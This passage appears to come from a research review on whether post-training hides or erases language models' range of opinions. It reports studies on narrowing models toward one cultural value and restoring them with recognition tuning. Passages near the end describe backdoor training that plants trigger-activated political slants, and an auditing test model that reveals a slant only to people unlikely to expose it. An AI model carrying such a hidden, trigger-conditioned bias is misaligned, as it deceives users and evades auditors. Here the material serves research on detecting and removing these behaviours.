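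Locks that make a model avoid the right answer can also inflate EDL. On a question with four options, a model without the relevant capability gives each one a probability of 25%, so encoding the right answer takes 2 bits. A locked model that has learned to avoid the right answer might give it 1%, which raises the figure to 6.6 bits. The first demonstration therefore adds more to EDL for the locked model, even though that model already has the capability. Tan, Du and Feng found a similar effect. Their random sequences contained 704 bits each, but Qwen2.5-0.5B needed 1,068 bits on average to encode one before training, because its predictions favored ordinary text. The adapter had to undo that bias before it could store anything measurable.

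The most serious problem for an evaluator is that an easy task may take few bits to learn even when it is completely new. An invented person's year of birth, if a hundred years are equally likely, amounts to less than 7 bits. No model could have contained this fact before training, so adding it is teaching by any definition, yet it takes no more information than unlocking a skill might. A bit count alone therefore can't distinguish teaching from elicitation. It measures how much information the training had to supply, and a hard-to-remove lock on an intact skill could easily require more than a simple new fact. A held-out recovery test can make the distinction because its training items give no clue to its test items.

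Kane and colleagues, who looked for hidden bad habits by fine-tuning a fraction of a model's parameters, deal with this by making comparisons instead of setting a threshold. They train the suspect model in separate runs, each with a different fraction of its parameters, and measure how well it learns a behaviour relative to the same model with all its parameters trained. They then repeat the procedure on models of similar size that they believe lack the behaviour, and on other behaviours that they don't expect to find in the suspect model. If the behaviour is merely easy to learn, the control models should also learn it with few parameters. The method needs control models that lack the behaviour, and there may be no such large language models for common knowledge or widely held opinions.

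## Narrowing a model's opinions on purpose and then restoring them

Researchers may never find a large model that lacks widely held opinions, but they can take a model that expresses several, train it toward one, and test what brings the others back. Dierking and colleagues did this with questions about cultural values. Of the experiments on opinions, theirs is the closest to a password lock, but it has no password to confirm that the model still has the ability. They trained each model toward one side of a disagreement and did nothing to preserve the other, so the training could have erased the opposing view. The only available ceiling for recovery is the model's score before the narrowing.

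### Questions with two reasonable answers

The test items come from *CDEval* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a set of 2,953 questions about everyday choices, each with two answers. The answers represent opposite sides of one of six cultural dimensions that the social psychologist Geert Hofstede proposed to explain differences between national cultures.

| Dimension | Low side | High side |
|---|---|---|
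| Power distance | Give everyone an equal voice and question authority | Accept hierarchy and defer to leaders |
| Individualism | Put obligations to the group first | Put personal choice and goals first |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Tolerate ambiguity and stay flexible | Seek predictability and clear structure |
| Achievement ("masculinity" in CDEval) | Value cooperation, care and quality of life | Value competition, status and material success |
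| Long-term orientation | Favour nearer-term outcomes | Favour persistence and thrift for future benefit |
| Indulgence | Let social norms limit enjoyment | Allow people to enjoy life freely |

One question about uncertainty avoidance is how detailed a trip's itinerary should be. The options are a detailed plan with dates, times and locations, or a plan left open. Both are reasonable, so if a model stops choosing the open plan even when told to value flexibility, its training is the likely cause.

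These questions are a rather simple test of perspective, because picking the option that fits a stated principle is easier than arguing a case well. A model would have to argue well to speak for a shopkeeper who opposes car-free streets, for example. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and research students checked by hand that the two options clearly expressed different orientations.

Dierking and colleagues kept 1,417 questions for training and 1,536 for testing. They put every question about work and family in the test set to see whether the effects reached topics outside the training data. Each training run used only one dimension, so it had between 219 and 254 questions.

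The *default* score is the share of test questions on which a model picks the trained side when the prompt names no perspective. To measure *steerability*, the researchers stated a principle, such as putting personal choice first, and told the model to follow it regardless of how it would otherwise answer. To measure *recognition*, they stated the same principle and asked only which option fitted it better. A question counts as steerable or recognised only if the model gets it right for both sides. Random guessing would therefore score about 25%, and a model that gave the same answer whichever principle it was given would score zero.

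### What one-sided training did

The researchers used three models, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4. They used SFT to train one copy of each model toward each side of each dimension, for twelve runs per model. All three models showed the same pattern, and the most detailed results are for Llama-3.1.

| Llama-3.1 on test questions | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After training on recognition questions |
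|---|---|---|---|
| Default on the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |

The default starts at 50% because the figure averages runs that narrowed the model toward opposite sides. Steerability fell from 88% to 27% in the first 48 updates, each of which used a single question with its options in one order. By contrast, Greenblatt and colleagues used roughly 80,000 answers to lock a model on mathematics. Forty-eight multiple-choice answers seem too few to erase what a language model has learned about hierarchy or individual freedom, so they more likely changed what the model did with that knowledge.

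The narrowing also spread beyond the topics in the training data, because the models had learned to favour a value and applied it wherever it was relevant. On questions about work and family, the final models chose the trained side 99% of the time and were steerable on about 1% of them.

One weakness of these scores is that they compare the probabilities of the answer letters A and B even when both are tiny. The training used the full text of the options, and three of the twelve narrowed models ended up giving the letters almost no probability. But the six models that still gave the letters at least 80% probability were no more steerable than the rest, so the scoring did not cause the collapse in steerability.

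Preference training could narrow the model's default opinions without greatly reducing its steerability. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO at several settings of a parameter that limits how far the model can move from its starting point. The default became almost completely one-sided at every setting. Recognition and steerability both stayed above 80% at the most restrictive setting but fell below 25% at the least restrictive. A one-sided default is therefore poor evidence that a model can no longer recognize or express the other side.

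Disagreement in the training data did little to prevent the narrowing. In another test, the researchers trained Llama-3.1 with reinforcement learning on preferences from invented populations. The strongest training produced a default of 92% when everyone preferred the same side, 93% when a quarter of the preferences went the other way, and 70% when 45% did. With a quarter dissenting, the reward model, which scores answers during this kind of training, scored the majority's answer higher on nearly every question.

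The researchers also tried to prevent narrowing rather than repair it. In a preliminary test on another Llama model, they rewarded one side of the achievement dimension and penalised the model if its answers about power distance strayed from a chosen mix of stances. The default on the rewarded dimension still went from 43% to 97%. On power distance, the gap between the model's mix and the chosen one fell from 0.58 to 0.24, on a statistic where zero is a perfect match. A second pair of dimensions gave a proportionally smaller improvement, from 1.12 to 0.67.

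### "Can't" and "won't"

Dierking and colleagues found that most of the narrowed models' steering failures were "can't" failures, in which the model also failed the recognition test on the same question. Only a small share were "won't" failures, in which the model recognised the right answer but did not give it.

"Can't" describes only how the model did on two tests. One-sided training had made one kind of option the right answer to every question. The model could have carried that habit over to the recognition test, choosing the same kind of option even when asked which one fits the opposite principle. Its recognition score of 11% is well below the 25% expected from random choice, which suggests that it usually gave the same answer for both principles. It could have done this because it didn't understand the principles, or because it understood them but had learned to disregard them.

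Recognition, as the test measures it, isn't strictly required for steering either. Before any training, Llama-3.1 was steerable on 88% of questions but passed the recognition test on only 76%. So on at least 12% of questions, it followed both principles correctly without passing the test meant to show that it could tell which answer each principle called for.

### What the models could still write

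The clearest sign that the model had retained the opposing view comes from its written answers. The researchers removed the options from the test questions, asked for a few sentences instead, and had another language model rate each reply on a seven-point scale, where 4 is balanced and 7 fully takes the requested side.

| Stage of one-sided SFT (Llama-3.1) | Steerability in multiple choice | Free-text score when asked for the opposing side |
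|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88% | 6.28 |
| After 48 updates | 27% | 5.94 |
| After 1,314 updates | 0.7% | 4.89 |
| End of training | 0.9% | 5.12 |

After 1,314 updates, the models chose the trained option on almost every question regardless of the instruction. But when the same models had to write an answer for the opposing side, their answers still leaned toward that side on average. GPT-4.1 mini also remained steerable in free text through most of its training, becoming less so only at the last two checkpoints.

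Part of this gap comes from the scoring. Each multiple-choice question is scored pass or fail, and a pass requires success for both sides, whereas the free-text score is an average that can fall gradually. Free-text ability also declined, from 6.28 to 5.12, which roughly halved the score's distance above the balanced point. Still, anyone who tested these models only with multiple choice would have concluded that the opposing view was gone.

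The models trained only on multiple choice, but their default position also shifted in free text. Unprompted answers went from 4.00, which is balanced, to 6.09, toward the side they were trained on. This one-sided default carried over to free writing more fully than the inability to write for the other side did.

Question format can also change the result in models that nobody has narrowed on purpose. When Wang and colleagues removed the options from sixty CDEval questions, GPT-4 gave a balanced answer to about five in six of them. Similarly, Tam (2026) argues in *The Neutral Mask* that a political test that makes a model agree or disagree with a statement may record a lean that doesn't appear in its ordinary answers, because the model cannot reply that there are arguments on both sides. When Tam gave the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B the beginnings of sentences on contested subjects, it responded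 with balanced lists of perspectives. Its activations still contained a direction that separated Democratic from Republican text, and earlier work had shown that pushing the model along this direction could bring out partisan writing.

### Repair by recognition questions alone

Dierking and colleagues then fine-tuned each of the twelve narrowed Llama-3.1 models on recognition questions about its own dimension, a procedure they call recognition tuning. Each example presented a principle, a question and two options, and the model learned to pick the option that fitted the principle. The examples covered both sides equally and never required the model to adopt a view. Recognition rose to 94% and steerability to 95%, while the models' default answers stayed on the side they had been narrowed towards for 90% of questions.

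This training used far more than a handful of demonstrations. Each question appeared four times, once for each combination of principle and option order, which gave 876 to 1,016 tasks per pass through the data. The final models trained for three passes, or about 2,600 to 3,000 updates. The researchers report that recognition and steerability exceeded 90% after "a small number of updates". Every update in the first pass uses a new task, so an early gain also means few examples were enough. The experiments with password-locked models trained on fixed sets of ten or fifty tasks, but no run here did, so the results do not establish how few would be enough.

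A count of tasks overstates how much the models had to learn. The questions and options were the same as in the one-sided training, and the training objective depended only on which of the two options the model favoured, not on how it worded an answer. The four tasks made from each question all depend on a single fact, which is which option goes with which principle. For a learner that started out undecided, this comes to one bit per question, or about 250 bits for a whole dimension. The narrowed models were strongly biased toward one answer, so the correct answers would have given them more information. Even so, the data contained no arguments for the opposing side and no examples of anyone speaking for it.

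Recognition tuning restored steerability on the same topics that the narrowing had affected. Steerability was 94% on questions about work and 93% on questions about family, although the tuning had covered neither topic. It was at least 77% in each of the twelve models. In ten of them, the default stayed on the trained side for at least 92% of questions. The clearest exception was the model trained toward short-term orientation, where that share fell to 35%, so recognition tuning undid much of the narrowing itself in that model.

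The evidence mostly suggests that the repair training elicited an existing ability rather than taught a new one. A few dozen answers had done most of the damage, the models could still write for the opposing side afterward, and information about which answers fit which principles restored their multiple-choice steerability. This evidence is less conclusive than a password would be. A model that understands ordinary language might learn to match options with principles fairly quickly even if it had never done so before, and the researchers had no such model for comparison. They also repaired each model using the same dimension they had narrowed. A more demanding test would use recognition questions about travel plans to repair a model narrowed on respect for authority. If that restored steerability on authority, the training would be very unlikely to have taught it.

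The failed recognition test therefore showed that neither of two similar prompts elicited the ability, not that it was beyond recovery. Under the definitions Greenblatt and colleagues use, the narrowed model may no longer have *possessed* the ability to choose the opposing answer in multiple choice, since no prompt the researchers tried elicited it reliably. The model probably still had the ability in the wider sense of a suppressed capability.

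Recognition tuning also restored only one kind of opinion diversity. The model would now give the opposing side if a user asked for it, but it would still nearly always give the trained side when the user named no perspective. An auditor who sampled only answers to prompts that named no perspective would have seen little sign of the restored diversity.

### Scores above the starting level

The repaired models did better than the original ones. If the starting score serves as the ceiling, the recovered share of steerability is

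(95 − 0.9) / (88 − 0.9) = 1.08

or 108%. Removing a lock should restore what was there before and add nothing to it. A share above 100% suggests that the training also taught the models something, or made them better at using this kind of prompt.

The excess is much larger in a second version of the experiment, which used real survey data. Dierking and colleagues took questions from the American Trends Panel, a survey series by the polling organisation Pew, and kept those on which two groups had opposing majorities of more than 65%. For politics, the groups were very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans, with 345 questions for training and 374 for testing. For religion, the groups were atheists and Protestants, with only 47 questions for training and 50 for testing.

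| Llama-3.1 on Pew questions | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics: recognition | 13% | 33% | 64% |
| Politics: steerability | 46% | 31% | 66% |
| Religion: recognition | 14% | 19% | 78% |
| Religion: steerability | 42% | 32% | 78% |

On politics, one-sided training lowered steerability by 15 points and recognition tuning raised it by 35, so the recovered share was 233%. The default only fell from 93% to 90% during recognition tuning. The religion results are noisier, since each test question counts for two percentage points, but a rise of 46 points is too large to be noise. The religion run is also the closest this experiment comes to a small fine-tune, since its 47 questions made only 188 tasks per epoch if the researchers built the tasks as they did for CDEval.

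The starting scores help explain the excess. Before narrowing, the model passed the recognition test on only 13% of the political questions, which is worse than chance. Llama-3.1's training data surely included a great deal about what liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans believe. It seems more likely that the model made too little use of the group named in the prompt, and that recognition tuning taught it to use that information. If so, the original score was not a ceiling, because the model had knowledge that the prompt could not bring out.

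Some of the gain could also come from new knowledge. Political opinions are correlated, so a model that learns how conservative Republicans answered one question about immigration can make a good guess at the next. The researchers removed redundant and near-duplicate questions, but the remaining ones are still not independent, as randomly assigned birthdays are. This makes the split between training and test questions weaker than in Deeb and Roger's held-out recovery test.

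Giving recognition tuning to the original, un-narrowed model would show how much of the narrowed model's gain is recovered ability. If tuning also brought the original model to 66% steerability on politics, up from 46%, the narrowing would have done no lasting harm, but only 15 of the 35 points the narrowed model gained would be recovered ability. Nobody knows the actual figure, because all the repair runs started from narrowed models.

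The survey results also weaken the link between recognition and steerability. On CDEval, the two fell and rose together, but on the Pew questions, one-sided training raised recognition (from 13% to 33% on politics) while steerability fell.

Dierking and colleagues warn that their recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so some of the improvement may be transfer between closely related tasks. The multiple-choice steering prompt tells the model to select the option that best matches a stated principle, which is almost exactly what the recognition questions train it to do. A model could improve at both by learning to follow stated principles, without getting better at representing the views behind them.

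The free-text results on CDEval partly address this concern. In that test, the model had to write as though the view were its own, without quoting or restating it. After recognition tuning, the steering score averaged 6.63 across both sides, compared with 6.28 for the original model, so the repair carried over to a task quite unlike recognition. But the average covers only usable answers, and about 13% of replies were malformed. In one of the twelve models, only 21% were usable.

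### Slants behind a trigger

Nobody appears to have published a direct equivalent of password-locking for opinions. In such an experiment, researchers would train a model to express a range of views only when a trigger is present, then count the demonstrations needed to restore that range without the trigger. Researchers have made models' opinions depend on triggers, but for other purposes.

Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, trained Llama-2 chat models to give slanted answers about abortion, OpenAI or Joe Biden. Depending on the model, either a particular word or the topic itself triggered the slant. On a scale from 0 to 1, the negativity of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers rose from 0.13 to as much as 0.61. They then tested two defences. One fine-tunes the model to make its activations change more consistently from layer to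 layer, and the other replaces suspicious words with those of a clean model. Both reduced the slant, but with either worse general performance or a lot of extra computing. These defences address the reverse of the problem with a narrowed chat model, because they remove a view that someone added and succeed when the model returns to its old default.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses triggers that depend on meaning instead of fixed words. One of its test models imitates a system that reveals a slant only to people who seem worth persuading and unlikely to expose it. To make the condition precise, the training data includes both examples that meet it and near misses that get an ordinary helpful answer. The model is meant to test whether an auditor can detect the slant. Models like this could be adapted to test recovery if the trigger brought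 out several views instead of one.

Fine-tuning on one-sided data without a trigger provides some evidence that a model's views can come from pretraining rather than from the demonstrations. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on answers about economics that leaned either left or right. The models' views also shifted on subjects far from economics. In one of the more extreme cases, a model trained on right-leaning economics attributed racial disparities mainly to skills and preferences instead of discrimination. Some left-leaning models became open to political violence. Economics answers can signal their writer's political camp but contain little about its views on race or violence, so the model must have drawn most of those views from its earlier training. However, this kind of fine-tuning replaces one default with another, and a model that had only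 switched sides would have no more diverse views than before.

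## Restoring opinion diversity in released chat models

Dierking and colleagues narrowed models and then repaired them, so they could compare each repaired model with the original. That comparison isn't possible for released chat models. Researchers usually use the base model instead, but it often fails to answer in the required form, so its score may greatly understate its knowledge. Several studies have widened the range of answers that models give. How much these results reveal about latent views depends on what knowledge a model needs to do well on each study's measure.

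### Tuning on tasks with many right answers

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on more than 90 tasks that have many acceptable outputs. The tasks come from over 40 sources and include predicting a person's survey answers, writing poems in a set form and drawing numbers from a random distribution. Each training sequence describes a task and then lists several outputs in random order. Where the task needs it, an input such as a survey question comes before each output. The model trains only on the outputs. To predict the first output, it has to spread its probability over everything that fits the description. As more answers from the same person appear, it can narrow its predictions to suit that person.

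Training took one pass through 38,800 sequences, but there were many more demonstrations than that because each sequence usually holds several outputs. The table gives averages for Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B on data from sources not used in training. Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence measures how far a model's answer probabilities are from the real distribution and is zero when the two match. Loss and accuracy are relative to the standard tuned model.

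| | Base | Chat | Tuned from base | Tuned from chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JS divergence from the real distribution | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| Loss on multiple-choice answers | 1.19 | 2.62 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice answers | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.02 |

The standard method starts from the base model, so it is an alternative to chat training. The last column shows the results of tuning a chat model instead. The tuned chat models matched the real distributions just as well, so post-training had not made the tuning less effective on this measure.

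The chat models' accuracy was almost the same as the base models', but their loss was more than twice as high. On the World Values Survey, the models predicted a respondent's answers from that person's earlier ones. The base version of Gemma was right 42.1% of the time, the chat version 40.4% and the tuned version 42.6%. Their losses were 1.50, 4.10 and 1.36, which correspond to typical probabilities for the respondent's actual answer of roughly 22%, 2% and 26%. The chat model picked the most likely answer nearly as well as the others, but it gave the alternatives far too little probability. Much of the improvement from tuning therefore seems to have come from correcting overconfidence. Post-training also significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons across the full set of tasks, and raised it in only seven.

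These results don't show whether a small fine-tune would have been enough. Models tuned from the base version on 3,900 sequences instead of 38,800 had a JS divergence of 0.086, no better than the 0.083 they started with. Sorensen and colleagues report no run of that size from the chat weights. The standard tuned models gave a wider range of answers, but on general benchmarks they did about as well as base models and usually worse than chat models. They also often ignored specific instructions such as "in five words".

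### Spread without knowledge

A model that answers at random has the greatest possible spread, but its answers don't reflect which groups hold which views. Suppose a city has equal numbers of cyclists and shopkeepers, and the three positions on car-free streets are expansion, exemptions and no change. Among cyclists, 70% want expansion, 20% exemptions and 10% no change. Among shopkeepers, 10% want expansion, 20% exemptions and 70% no change. The next table compares four imaginary models that answer on behalf of each group. The effective number of positions is the number of equally common positions that would give the same spread (the exponential of the entropy). Total variation is the share of a model's answers that would have to change to match the group's.

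| What the model does | Effective number of positions | Average total variation | Average JS divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always favours expansion | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Picks a position at random | 3.0 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Always gives the group's most common position | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Gives the positions in the group's real shares | 2.2 | 0 | 0 |

The random model has more spread than the perfectly accurate one. Its JS divergence is also over three quarters lower than the first model's, and by that measure it beats a model that correctly identifies each group's majority preference. JS divergence rises sharply when a model gives almost no probability to views that people hold. A large drop, such as the chat models' from 0.228 to 0.069, can therefore come mostly from less confident answers.

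The same doubt applies to the smallest repair in this literature. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *COLD-Steer*, used only ten survey questions, each with the distribution of one demographic group's answers, and did not train the model at all. COLD-Steer estimates how one training step would change the model's activations and adds that change directly:

new activations = h − (η/N) × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)

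Here h stands for the activations at one layer, N is the number of examples, η is the step size, and gᵢ is the direction of change in h that would most increase the loss on example i.

On OpinionQA, a set of questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, this brought Llama-2-7B-chat's answers closer to those of all eight groups tested. For Republicans, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of mismatch, fell from 2.38 to 0.97, and total variation fell from 0.57 to 0.47. For Black respondents, KL divergence fell from 2.43 to 0.86, and total variation fell from 0.56 to 0.46. Sharma and Trivedi compared the method with the unsteered chat model and with a trained steering vector, but not with random answers or the base model.

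Random answers might have done as well or better. In the invented city, their total variation from the group's shares is 0.37. With four options, it would reach 0.47 only if opinion were very lopsided, for example if 72% of a group chose the same answer. Their KL divergence from the group's shares would be 0.30 in the city and at most 1.39 for any question with four options. The formula also adds the same change to the activations for every question, so it can carry little information about particular issues. It could easily have worked by lowering the probability the model gives its top option.

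A second version of COLD-Steer approximates the effect of a training step more closely. It runs the model once with its original weights and once with weights moved slightly in the direction given by the examples, then scales up the difference. This version worked best on most of the study's other tasks but failed on opinions. For Republicans, KL divergence stayed at about 2.4 and total variation rose to 0.72. Sharma and Trivedi could not explain the failure. Because the version closer to real training failed, the cruder version's success is weak evidence that actually training on ten examples would restore a chat model's range of opinions.

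### Learning which groups hold which views

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, did include random answers in their comparison. They trained models with LoRA to predict how 22 groups of Americans, such as Southerners, Hindus or people earning under $30,000, had answered 3,229 Pew questions. For each of the about 71,000 pairs of group and question, the models learned to reproduce the full distribution of answers.

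They tested the models on OpinionQA, whose surveys they had left out of the training data. They measured error with Wasserstein distance, which accounts for the order of the options. If a group says "somewhat likely", answering "very likely" therefore counts as a smaller error than answering "very unlikely".

| Llama-2-7B (base) on OpinionQA | Distance from people's answers |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 0.178 |
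| Best prompt, no fine-tuning | 0.173 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.106 |
| A resample of the same respondents | 0.031 |

The last row is a practical limit, because even a second sample of people would differ a little from the first. The prompted base model covered 3% of the distance from random answers to this limit, and the fine-tuned model covered 49%. Two other ways of describing the group in the prompt did worse than random answers. A much larger base model, Llama-3-70B, covered 27% when prompted and 57% after fine-tuning.

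Suh and colleagues also tested whether the model used the group named in the prompt, because a model could match every group's answers more closely just by learning what Americans think on average. Among real people, the further apart two groups are in education, the more their answers differ. The fine-tuned Llama-2-7B reproduced this pattern, even for education levels missing from its training data, but the prompted base model did not. Random answers would not produce this pattern, so it is much better evidence of knowledge than a wider spread of answers.

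It isn't clear how much of that knowledge came from the training. The model also improved for age groups, though none were among the 22 training groups. For people aged 18 to 29, the distance fell from 0.185 to 0.096. The model may have used pretraining text about young people or inferred their views from related groups such as liberals. In either case, post-training had not hidden this ability, because the model was a base model and still could not be steered by naming a group before the fine-tuning. The fine-tuning added an ability that the base model had lacked, at least in a form that prompts could reach.

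Suh and colleagues also fine-tuned the chat version of Llama-2-7B. Before fine-tuning, it did worse than the base model because it put most of its probability on a single option letter, such as A. Fine-tuning spread its answers out and improved its scores considerably. But most of their work concerns base models, and even their smallest training set, a quarter of the full data, had about 18,000 pairs. That set gave 72% to 78% of the total improvement. They estimate that Mistral-7B would need 25 times the full set to bring its distance down from 0.096 to 0.07.

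A less demanding task is to name only a group's most common answer. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) compared several ways of training models to do this, using 77,000 examples from OpinionQA. Llama 3 8B was right 53.5% of the time when prompted to reason step by step, 65.8% after SFT on reasoning written by another model, 67.7% after SFT on the answers, and 72.3% after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. Reinforcement learning needed only 25% to 30% of the examples to match the other methods, but that is still about 19,000 to 23,000 examples.

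Most of these runs also started from base models, so there was no chat training to undo. The exception was reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which reached 70.2%. Success with rewards alone is weaker evidence of existing ability here than in mathematics, because a survey question has only a few options. A model that could not predict conservatives' answers would still often be rewarded by chance and could learn from those rewards.

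High accuracy on this task also doesn't require diversity within a group. The imaginary model that gives every shopkeeper the same opinion would score 100%. When Suh and colleagues trained a model on only the most common answer to each question, it matched the real distributions worse than models trained with any other method they tried.

### Where post-training loses diversity

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied the open model Olmo 3 7B at successive stages of its training. Its developers released a checkpoint after each stage for two main versions: Think, which reasons at length before answering, and Instruct, which answers directly. Both went through SFT, then DPO preference training, then reinforcement learning. For each prompt in 15 tasks, the researchers sampled 16 answers and measured how much the answers differed in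 meaning.

| Change in diversity (percentage points of the base model's level) | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Other versions, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average. The two main versions used the same methods on different data, so the method alone does not determine where diversity disappears. Think's SFT data came from only two other models, which probably made its answers more uniform. Its loss was especially large, at 78%, on PRISM, a set of conversations about values and controversial topics. Making Think answer without reasoning first did not restore diversity, so the narrowing was in its weights.

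Instruct's SFT began from the already narrowed Think checkpoint. It recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity, but used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. The developers weren't trying to restore diversity, and nobody has tested how many of those examples the recovery required.

Some of the diversity that post-training removed came from wrong answers. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among correct answers only. Less than 10% of the loss remained on one programming test, so nearly all of it came from removing wrong answers, but 83% remained on a test of following instructions. Opinions can't be filtered for correctness in this way. The researchers also warn that their measures can detect a narrower range of answers but can't identify which perspectives have gone. On PRISM, Think's answers still tended to contradict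 one another despite their similarity, and the researchers could not tell whether this came from a real plurality of views or from incoherence.

Kumar and colleagues studied advice rather than opinions in the same Instruct checkpoints. They used a language model to sort replies to personal problems into five styles: constructive support, constructive challenge, a failed form of each (comfort that bypasses the person's own judgement, and harsh cynicism), and neutral practical help. The share of constructive support rose from 27% in the base model to 70% after SFT and ended at 74%. The effective number of styles fell from 3.73 to 2.33, compared with 4.08 for human replies.

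The base model's variety was close to the human level, but its choice of style had little relation to the situation. Its agreement with the style of the human reply to the same problem was 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the chat model's was 0.08. In this respect the base model was close to the model that answers at random, so restoring its spread would not restore good judgement about when to challenge someone. The fall in spread also depends on which judge classifies the replies. All three language models that Kumar and colleagues used as judges labelled more replies as constructive support after post-training, but by the labels of two of them, the effective number of styles rose, from 2.48 to 3.01 and from 2.72 to 3.05.

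### Restoring variety without making advice worse

To restore the variety, Kumar and colleagues first fine-tuned the chat model with LoRA on 6,610 human replies, either alone or preceded by a plan or reasoning. The effective number of styles rose to between 4.08 and 4.40, at least as high as in the human replies, but agreement with the human style rose to only about 0.21. Where the human had challenged someone constructively, 57% to 68% of the models' replies were cynical instead. In a blind comparison, 178 people with experience of giving advice ranked each fine-tuned model above the original chat model only about a quarter of the time. The model trained on replies alone also lost 18 percentage points on the GSM8K mathematics problems.

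The human replies had changed both the model's approach and how it wrote, so the researchers tried to separate the two. They gave the chat model a rationale based on the human reply, had it write its own advice, and kept the versions closest to the human's approach. They fine-tuned the model on 1,825 examples chosen this way, then used reinforcement learning to reward quality. The final model is given only the person's situation. In a second study, 159 raters expected its advice to be more helpful in the long run than the original model's in 56% of comparisons, and were evenly split on which the person would prefer at the time. They also rated the new model's advice slightly more harmful, by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale. The model's scores on general benchmarks hardly changed.

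Some evidence suggests that the original chat model could already give constructive challenges. When the situation called for one, six attempts with an ordinary prompt produced at least one constructive challenge in 8% of cases, and guidance drawn from the human reply raised this to about 22%. But even 64 guided attempts produced none in over half the cases. Some of the guidance came from harsh human replies, which probably pushed the model toward harshness. Where the human reply was constructive, 64 guided attempts succeeded in 59% of cases, compared with 38% without guidance.

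The researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict the appropriate style from the chat model's activations before it replied. The classifier identified 75% of the situations that called for a constructive challenge, but the model offered one in only 5% of them. The gap might reflect relevant knowledge that the model had but did not use, although much of the information was available from the wording of the situation alone. Across three styles, a classifier that used only the model's initial representation of the words averaged 60% accuracy, compared with 65% for one that used the model's later activations.

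### How much correct content each result needs

The table orders the repairs by how much a model must get right to score well, from least to most. A dash means the study gives no comparable score.

| What the repair restored | Study and model | Training examples | Measure | Base | Chat | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that differ in meaning | Karouzos and colleagues, Olmo 3 7B | 2.2 million | Share of base diversity | 100% | 38% (Think after SFT) | 62% (Instruct after SFT) |
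| Several styles of advice | Kumar and colleagues, Olmo 3 7B | 6,610 | Effective number of styles | 3.73 | 2.33 | 4.08–4.40 |
| Less one-sided survey answers | Sharma and Trivedi, Llama-2-7B | 10 | KL divergence, Republicans | – | 2.38 | 0.97 |
| Views and other outputs in realistic shares | Sorensen and colleagues, three models | 38,800 sequences | JS divergence | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 |
| Each group's most common answer | Zhang and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 77,000 | Accuracy | 53.5% | – | 72.3% |
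| Each group's full range of answers | Suh and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | 71,000 | Wasserstein distance | 0.173 | Worse than base | 0.106 (from base) |
| A constructive style that suits the situation | Kumar and colleagues, Olmo 3 7B | 1,825, then reinforcement learning | Accuracy over three styles | – | 30.8% | 44.9% |

Random answers would do well in the first two rows and possibly in the third, the only row with a result from a handful of examples. Doing well in the next three requires increasingly detailed knowledge of what people think, and the studies behind them used tens of thousands of examples. The last row requires judgement about individual cases as well as competent writing, and the repaired model still chose the wrong style there more often than the right one.

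The researchers mostly used the data they had and did not look for the smallest set that would work, so the table's example counts don't show how many each repair needs. The counts also don't rise steadily down the table. The 1,825 examples in the last row came from the chat model's own writing, so they mainly had to teach it which of its possible replies to choose, while the survey examples had to convey, or at least bring out, what each group believed about each issue.

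## Whether results on locked skills carry over to opinions

Fine-tuning on a few demonstrations can often restore a skill locked behind a password. If fine-tuning on a few varied answers widens a chat model's range of opinions, one could infer by analogy that post-training had hidden those opinions. This inference assumes that post-training makes some views less likely without removing them, and that the small fine-tune reverses this change instead of teaching the model new views.

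### What preference training does in theory

Preference training usually rewards a model for the answers people prefer and penalises it for moving away from the model it started as. For any one prompt, it tries to maximise

average reward − (1/β) × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the new model's answer probabilities are from the starting ones, and a larger β makes the penalty weaker. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the ideal solution in a few lines by setting the derivative to zero. In the notation used here, it is

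new probability of y = starting probability of y × e^(β × r(y)) / Z

where r(y) is the reward for answer y, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Training therefore only reweights the answers the model could already give.

Dierking and colleagues apply this formula to opposing perspectives. If every answer on one side earns the same reward, and every answer on the other side earns Δ less, then

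new odds = starting odds × e^(βΔ)

Suppose a model is equally likely to support and to oppose expanding a city's car-free streets, and the scaled reward gap βΔ is 4 in favor of support. Since e⁴ is about 55, the odds of support become about 55 to 1, and the probability of opposition falls to about 1.8%.

| Answer | Before training | Scaled reward | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports expansion | 50% | 4 | 98.2% |
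| Opposes it because of deliveries | 30% | 0 | 1.1% |
| Opposes it because of disabled access | 20% | 0 | 0.7% |

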